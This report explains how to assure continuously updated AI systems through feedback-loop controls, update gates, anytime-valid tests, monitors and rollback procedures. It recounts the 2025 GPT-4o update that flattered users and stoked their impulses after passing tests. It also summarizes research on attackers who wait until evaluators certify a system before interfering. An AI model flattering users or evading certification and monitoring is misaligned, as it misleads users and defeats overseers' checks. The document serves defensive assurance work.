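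If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $600, the 150 repayments bring in $15,000 and the 50 defaults lose $30,000, so the test costs the lender $15,000. A loan avoids a loss on average only if the chance of repayment is at least about 86%, so on financial grounds the lender was right to turn down the group as a whole. But suppose that 40 of the 200 had short credit histories and 38 of those repaid. That is a repayment rate of 95%, so the model may be rejecting profitable customers. The lender should confirm this with a second random sample, because anyone who examines enough subgroups will find one that did well by luck.

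A lender could learn more for the same money by approving borderline applicants with a probability of 10%, so that each one approved counts for 10, and the riskiest with a probability of 0.5%, so that each one approved counts for 200. But a single default among the riskiest would then change the estimate by 200 people.

Random approval also doesn't show whether the lender's terms cause defaults. To find that out, the lender would have to offer the ordinary interest rate to randomly chosen high-risk borrowers and compare their default rate with that of similar borrowers who pay more.

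### When lives or liberty are at stake

A randomly approved borrower who defaults may end up with debts and a damaged credit record. In medicine and policing, the harm can be much worse. Adam and colleagues argue that clinics wouldn't accept randomization even if it fixed the feedback loop, because two similar patients might get inconsistent predictions and doctors would lose trust in the system.

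Hospitals randomize treatments in clinical trials, usually on the grounds that nobody yet knows which treatment is better. The same reasoning can justify withholding a new model's warnings from some patients for a limited time. This justification becomes much weaker once there is good evidence that the warnings save lives.

A small permanent holdout may be the worst choice. Suppose a warning system prevents one death for every 500 patients, and a hospital withholds it from 200 patients a year. Withholding it would be expected to cause 0.4 additional deaths a year. If about 10% of these patients die anyway, the random variation in the holdout's death rate is about 2 percentage points, ten times the effect the hospital is trying to detect. The hospital would put patients at risk and learn almost nothing about whether the system prevents deaths. A trial across many hospitals, with an ethics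 board and a rule for stopping early, would be easier to defend.

Operators can often give extra care at random instead of withholding care at random. For example, the wrist program could give a random 2% of unflagged X-rays a second reading, as suggested earlier, and no patient would lose anything by it. A court could similarly test a model that recommends detention by releasing a few randomly chosen people who score just above its cutoff, although this moves some of the risk to the public.

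Sending police patrols to random districts exposes more people to stops and searches, and withdrawing them at random may leave victims without help. Unlike patients in a trial, the people affected have not consented to the experiment. A police department should therefore exhaust other sources of evidence before experimenting with patrols.

### Learning without randomization

As a first step, hospitals can track which patients a prediction affected, as Vaid urges in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* Without such records, nobody can tell a wrong prediction from a successful treatment. Vaid and colleagues tried giving the model data on which patients had received care because of a prediction, and also tried leaving those patients out of the training data, but neither fully restored performance.

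Excluding patients from the retraining data worked better in Adam and colleagues' simulation. Discarding the records of every patient the model had predicted would die came closest to the ideal of removing only the corrupted records. The results may differ because the simulations were based on different assumptions about how doctors respond to predictions, so a hospital can't choose a remedy until it knows whether doctors' responses to its model's predictions tend to cause the predicted outcomes or prevent them.

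Adam and colleagues also propose a simple test for self-fulfilling predictions, which treats a jump in the model's apparent success rate as a warning sign. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients died before the hospital introduced the model, and the model would have predicted 60 of those deaths. Afterward, its false alarms lead to 30 more deaths, so it has predicted 90 of 130, and its apparent success rate rises from 60% to 69%. A rise of this size could be chance with 1,000 patients in each period, but would be clearly detectable with 10,000. The test can't rule out other causes, such as a change in which patients the hospital admits.

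Another approach compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. If the wrist program flags every X-ray that scores above 0.50, images scoring 0.49 and 0.51 should contain fractures about equally often. If radiologists report fractures in 22% of the images scoring 0.49 and 30% of those scoring 0.51, the flag is probably affecting what they report. This comparison only measures the flag's effect near the cutoff, so it can't be used to estimate the effect on X-rays that score 0.10.

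Operators can also compare model versions to estimate how predictions affect outcomes. A single fixed model always gives the same prediction to people with the same characteristics, so operators can't tell from the data what a different prediction would have done. This is one reason the effect is hard to learn from ordinary records, the problem studied in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). A frequently updated system gives similar people different predictions at different times, which helps if the operator records which version made each prediction and nothing else important changed in between. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) looks for signs in a data stream that a model's own predictions caused a change. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, also cites methods for estimating such effects without randomization.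 All of these methods rely on assumptions that the operator may not be able to check.

The safest substitute is a source of outcomes that the system doesn't influence. In the patrol example, the city could survey 500 residents of each district about crimes they had experienced. If the answers were similar in both, the city would know that the records of 41 and 10 are misleading, without sending the patrol anywhere. People who distrust the police may not want to answer questions from officers, so someone else should carry out the survey.

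## Whether testing every update is enough

Surveys, random holdouts, anchor sets and calls to customers all take work, and an operator may reasonably ask whether they are necessary. If every new version must pass an update gate before release, a continuously learning system is just a series of frozen models, and engineers already know how to assure a frozen model. A good gate would also catch a bad version whether the cause was an attacker, a tired labeler or a flawed reward.

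A gate might also settle the "update problem" in medical AI, which *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* describes as the choice between approving one locked version and approving a system that can keep learning. With a gate, patients would get the improvements, but only from versions that had passed.

Testing every update works only if the gate tests for the right things and its mistakes stay rare over the whole series of updates.

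### A bad update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It was one of a handful of major updates in a year, so OpenAI's engineers had far more time to test it than Cursor's have in a five-hour cycle.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a sycophantic update got through testing. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

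Before release, offline tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged flattery. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI released the update because of the good results from the user trial, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

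The trial was a weak check on this change because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident.

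OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the user trial looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Most of these changes strengthen the checks on an update before release, but OpenAI also said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

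Someone who thinks gates are sufficient can fairly say that this gate lacked one test, which OpenAI has since promised to add. But somebody has to think of a test before it can go into the gate, and knowing what has changed in the feedback is one of the best ways to do so. If a reviewer had compared highly rated replies with poorly rated ones before the thumbs data was used as a reward, flattery would have been an obvious thing to test for.

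### What slips through in a year

A system that updates every five hours releases about 1,750 versions a year. Suppose that 1% of new versions are materially worse and the gate stops 90% of those. The number that reach users in a year is

1,750 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 1.75

and the chance of at least one is about 83%. With quarterly updates and the same gate, the operator could expect one bad release every 250 years. These rates are invented, and a bad version might last only five hours before another replaces it. But if the next version starts from the same weights, it will probably inherit the damage.

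Small losses can also add up, as in the earlier example of weakening refusals. If the gate lets each version score up to 0.1 percentage points below its predecessor, the system may lose 10 points in 100 updates, or about three weeks, without failing a test.

Making the gate stricter doesn't help much, because a loss of 0.1 percentage points is so hard to measure. If the assistant answers 90% of questions correctly and each version gets a different set of questions, the operator would need about 720,000 questions per version for that loss to exceed two standard errors. A drop from 90% to 80% between the first version and the hundredth would reach that threshold with about 100 questions per version. Asking both versions the same questions would reduce these numbers, but comparing distant versions would still take far fewer questions than comparing neighboring ones.

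### Gradual loss in medical software

Drug approval can have the same problem. Regulators may approve a new drug if a trial shows that it isn't worse than an existing one by more than a small margin. If each new drug is compared only with the most recent one, treatments can gradually get worse, which statisticians call *bio-creep*.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated the same process for software that detects a disease. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was no more than five points worse than the reference on either measure and better on at least one.

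They compared several approval rules. "Reset" tests each new version against the latest approved one, and "Baseline" tests it against the first. "BAC", short for bad approval count, requires a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It limits the expected number of bad approvals in any stretch of 15 updates. "BABR" is similar but allows more approvals after the manufacturer proves a real improvement.

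In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. In another, quality rose at first and then repeatedly fell and recovered. The final sensitivity was:

| Approval rule | Versions slowly getting worse | Quality rising and falling |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
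| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset let the software deteriorate in the first simulation because each step looked acceptable. Baseline did badly in the second because, once the software had become much better than the original, a new version could lose most of that improvement and still beat the original. An operator should therefore compare each candidate with both the first release and the best version since.

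The stricter rules slow down good updates. When every proposal was four points better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the simulation was 75% under BAC and 79% under a rule that approved everything. Feng and colleagues also found that BAC worked poorly when the ranking of the versions kept changing. They say such rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up a lot of improvement, and suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule in between.

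The rules' guarantees hold for a patient population that stays the same. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), allows the population to change gradually and gives the software the option of making no prediction. The wrist-fracture program, for example, could pass a difficult X-ray to a radiologist. If each referral carries a fixed penalty, the method keeps the average penalty from errors and referrals close to that amount or below it.

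This guarantee still requires correct labels for a random sample of patients in each period, and radiologists who have come to rely on the program may not supply them. A gate can therefore replace the checks on feedback only if somebody already keeps the test labels independent of that feedback.

### Tests that stay valid when repeated

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. On a healthy system, a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20, so an operator who runs 100 independent tests has a 99.4% chance of at least one. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that traditional confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, so they are not valid if the operator watches the results and stops when they look bad.

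An *anytime-valid* test avoids this. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) defines it as one whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a preset limit, even if data keeps arriving forever. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can check the balance after every conversation and raise the alarm if it reaches $20.

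*Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (2026) applies this kind of betting to a candidate that runs on the same inputs as the current version. The operator can compare the two while customers see only the current version's answers.

Approving many updates needs a different safeguard, because a bad version's small chance of passing by luck adds up over many updates, just as a poisoning campaign's chance of getting past a filter does over many attempts. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, solve this by giving each successive update a smaller share of a fixed error budget. Leaving out a part reserved for a reference analysis, update number *r* gets

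δᵣ = 6δ / (π²r²)

where δ is the acceptable chance of ever releasing a bad version. The shares add up to δ however many updates there are. With δ at 0.5%, the first update gets about 0.3% and the tenth about 0.003%.

Each update then needs more evidence than the last, but the amount grows slowly. Under this budget, the calculation behind the 3/*n* bound gives about 5,800 tests without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.1% for the first version, and about 20,700 for the 1,750th. A year of updates, one every five hours, would need roughly 33 million tests in total.

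The tests also have to be new each time. Sun and colleagues give the extreme case of a version that passes a fixed benchmark perfectly because it makes the right decision on every stored test case, but makes the wrong one on everything else. A gate that reports only coarse results reveals less about its test cases. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) develops ways to reuse a test set safely while approving more of the good updates than earlier methods did.

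Sun and colleagues tested their method on two AI systems that analyze data, one for drug studies and one for product trials. A language model proposed a change to each system in each of ten rounds. The systems were meant to claim a nonexistent effect at most 5% of the time. Without validation, the rates reached 9.8% and 18.3%, but with it they stayed at or below 4.5%. The validated systems kept 82% and 96% of the ability to detect real effects that the best valid updates would have given them.

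That result depends on simulated data with known right answers, and the guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. Nobody can generate 33 million realistic customer conversations with trustworthy answers, so the operator of the support assistant would have to release less often, accept a weaker claim, or also rely on other evidence.

A smaller, fixed set of tests is still useful. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a frozen suite of important tasks and past failures after every change to the model, prompt or document collection. Reviewers look for new factual errors or weaker refusals, and don't expect identical wording. The suite is good at preventing old faults from returning, and fresh cases can reveal new ones.

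### Watching a version after release

A *staged release* limits how many people a bad version can reach. The support assistant's operator might run a candidate alongside the current version for a day without showing customers its replies, then give it to 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone. With 100,000 conversations a day, the 1% stage covers about 1,000 of them. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has about a 63% chance of appearing on the first day of that stage. Detecting rarer faults requires longer stages, so an operator that trains every five hours may still want to release only once a week.

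After release, the operator needs an alarm that works even as the versions change. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, studied models that adjust their weights to new inputs without any labels. Such models can collapse to nearly zero accuracy without anyone noticing. The proposed alarm goes off when

L > U + ε

where *L* is an anytime-valid lower bound on the average error of all the versions used so far, *U* is an upper bound on the original model's error, and ε is the loss the operator will tolerate. Because the comparison is always with the original, a long series of small losses eventually triggers the alarm.

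Averaging over a long period can delay the alarm, though. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 100 days and then jumps to 15%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the average takes another 25 days to reach the limit, and allowing for statistical uncertainty would lengthen the delay. Restarting the average at each release, an option in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, would make the alarm respond sooner. The operator should still keep the original model as the standard, and has to divide the false-alarm allowance among the restarted tests.

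When no correct labels are available, Schirmer and colleagues use the model's own uncertainty in place of its errors. This detected harmful changes reliably in their experiments, but it works only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. A model that has learned a falsehood from poisoned feedback may be very sure of it, so operators of continuously learning systems need at least a small stream of independently checked answers.

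### Stopping the learning and undoing it

A warning from testing is useful only if everyone knows what happens next. When testers doubted the GPT-4o update, there was no rule for acting on their doubts, so managers had to decide whether to trust the testers or the metrics. An operator should decide in advance which results are grounds for stopping training or withdrawing a version, and who can order it. That person's job shouldn't depend on shipping the next version.

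Pausing training is a milder step than stopping the service. If labelers' standards have shifted, the operator can pause training and keep serving the current version. If customers are getting dangerous answers, the operator has to switch them to an approved earlier version, or to human agents if no earlier version is safe.

Training should stop before the rollback starts. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the old GPT-4o. If training continued during that time, a loop that updates the model every five hours would produce four or five more versions from the same bad data. The operator would then have to find out where the fault began.

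1. Engineers test stored versions for the fault. By repeatedly halving the range, they can find the first bad version among 1,750 in about 11 tests, provided the fault persisted once it appeared.
2. They use the source records to find the feedback that entered training between the last sound version and the first bad one.
3. They remove the corrupted items, along with any memories or stored replies that came from the bad versions.
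4. They retrain from the last sound version on the remaining feedback, and the result goes through the whole gate again.

If engineers restore the old weights but leave the corrupted feedback in the training data, the next round of training may bring the fault back. Without frequent saved versions, they may not be able to trace the fault. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that online updates keep changing the model, which makes version control harder and causes harder to find. Storage is manageable for small models. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a version every five hours for a year would take about 25 terabytes. The operator of a much larger model might keep one version a day.

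### Attackers who wait for approval

A gate shows the operator how a version behaved during its tests. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that these results can mean little when an attacker can wait. If the attacker does nothing until evaluators have certified the system, then during evaluation it looks exactly like a system that nobody is attacking.

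Suppose the certificate permits *H* further tasks without inspection. A task fails with probability *v* under attack and *p* otherwise, and the evaluators certify an unattacked system with a probability of at least 1 − γ. The attacker can then cause an expected number of extra failures of at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

With 1,000 tasks, failure rates of 50% and 1%, and a 95% chance of certification, that is about 466 extra failures. A more demanding or longer test can't lower this figure if it still certifies unattacked systems equally often.

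The proof assumes that the attacker can tell when certification has happened, keeps access afterward, and can avoid changing anything observed during the tests. It also assumes that inspection ends after certification and that nobody can revoke the certificate. In a simulated banking environment, interference after certification led to security violations in 96 of 192 tasks, compared with none of 191 without it.

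Singh's attacker interferes with a system while it operates, and Singh cautions that applying the exact results to poisoned memory or backdoors learned in training would require showing that the same assumptions hold. The theorem is an argument against ending monitoring once an update passes its gate, since a customer who can rate answers all year can wait until an audit is over. It isn't an argument against the gates themselves, because an operator can withdraw a version at any time.

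Singh describes a monitor that keeps checking the system and permanently stops it once failures exceed a reference rate by too much. With this monitor, the number of failures above that rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, instead of in proportion to it, even if the attacker can see the monitor's calculations. In live tests, violations fell from 12 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, and the monitor raised no alarms in 48 runs without an attack.

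Much of the drop in violations came from the system doing less work, because it completed only about 12 of the 24 tasks before the monitor stopped it. Violations per completed task still fell, from 50% to about 31%. The method also needs trustworthy records, and it can't help when the first failure is irreversible.

### Estimating which part of the system is at fault

A stop rule shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify what to repair. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that estimates how much of a system's risk comes from its data, its hardware and its model. The monitor predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings. When an interaction differs from the prediction, it infers which component might explain the difference and updates its estimates. It can then reject new training data, limit computing power, switch to a safer model or require human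 approval.

The paper proves many guarantees, each under stated assumptions. One says that all three components will stay within their risk limits over a chosen period with, for example, 95% probability. If the period has 100 steps and the allowance is spread evenly, the chance of a violation for each component at each step can be no more than

0.05 / (3 × 100) ≈ 0.017%

and the monitor's estimates of those chances must be accurate. By the 3/*n* rule, even confirming that a violation is this rare would take about 18,000 independent observations without one. Banerjee and Raju say that conditions like this have to be established for each deployment, and that their division of risk into three parts is an operational approximation that may not identify the true causes.

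CENTRY's range of responses is useful for planning because it includes acting on both the data and the model. But the monitor also learns from the system's behavior, so it could come to classify a gradual decline as normal. An operator using it would still need anchor items and a fixed reference version to check the monitor.

### The controls in order

The support assistant's operator could arrange its controls along the six steps of the feedback loop. The thresholds would differ for other products.

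| Step | Owner | Measure | Trigger | Action | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Serve answers | Product team | Outcomes for a random 1% of customers on the reference version | New version does clearly worse | Move customers to the reference version | Version behind each answer, and the probability of any random choice |
| 2. Record feedback | Fraud team | Weekly and cumulative counts by account and subject | Count more than three standard deviations above normal | Quarantine the items and investigate | Account, time, conversation and model version |
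| 3. Create the signal | Head of customer service | Anchor results, and the reward compared with 200 customer calls a week | Anchor results move by 5 points, or reward and calls diverge | Hold back new labels and review the reward | Labeler, guideline version, judge version and reward rule |
| 4. Train | Engineers | Discard rates, rates of behavior, and trial training without suspicious batches | Unexplained change in behavior | Stop training and exclude the batch | Starting version and every item used |
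| 5. Test | Reviewer outside the training team | Probe questions, fresh cases, and comparisons with the first and best versions | Any serious safety failure, or too large a total loss | Block the version | Results, objections and error budget spent |
| 6. Release | Operations manager | Independently checked errors at each stage | Anytime-valid alarm | Stop learning, roll back and remove bad data | Time, decision, versions and data removed |

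These controls take a lot of staff time. At ten minutes each, the customer calls alone take about 33 hours a week. Relabeling 400 anchor items at two minutes each adds about 13 hours a month. The probe questions and counts take much less staff time because software can run them.

### Comparison with assuring a fixed model

| | Static-model assurance | Controls on the feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
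| Object of the claim | One version is fit for a stated use. | The process keeps producing versions that are fit for that use. |
| Evidence | Independent tests and evidence about the design, mostly from before release | The same tests for each version, plus source records, anchor results, independent outcomes and live monitoring |
| How long it holds | Until the version, its use or its surroundings change | Only while the checks continue and their assumptions hold |
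| Attacker's access | Training data before release, and inputs afterward | Inputs and training data throughout the system's life |
| Cost | Mostly before each release | Continuing staff time, slower updates and more data about users |

Testing every update is often enough. It suffices if updates are rare enough for a full set of tests each time, the test labels come from a source the system doesn't influence, only a few trusted people supply feedback, and the results of one version are known before the next one ships. The runway camera could meet all four conditions if its engineers checked dismissed warnings against flight records. The wrist-fracture program comes close under its predetermined change control plan, with quarterly updates and CT scans to settle the test labels, but it would still need the second readings of some unflagged X-rays.

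Low stakes can also justify fewer controls. A film service that recommends too many war films does little harm, and it can reverse a bad update within hours. It may need only a random holdout and a saved earlier version. The support assistant needs more controls because anyone can rate its answers and some answers are about whether a heater is safe in a bathroom.
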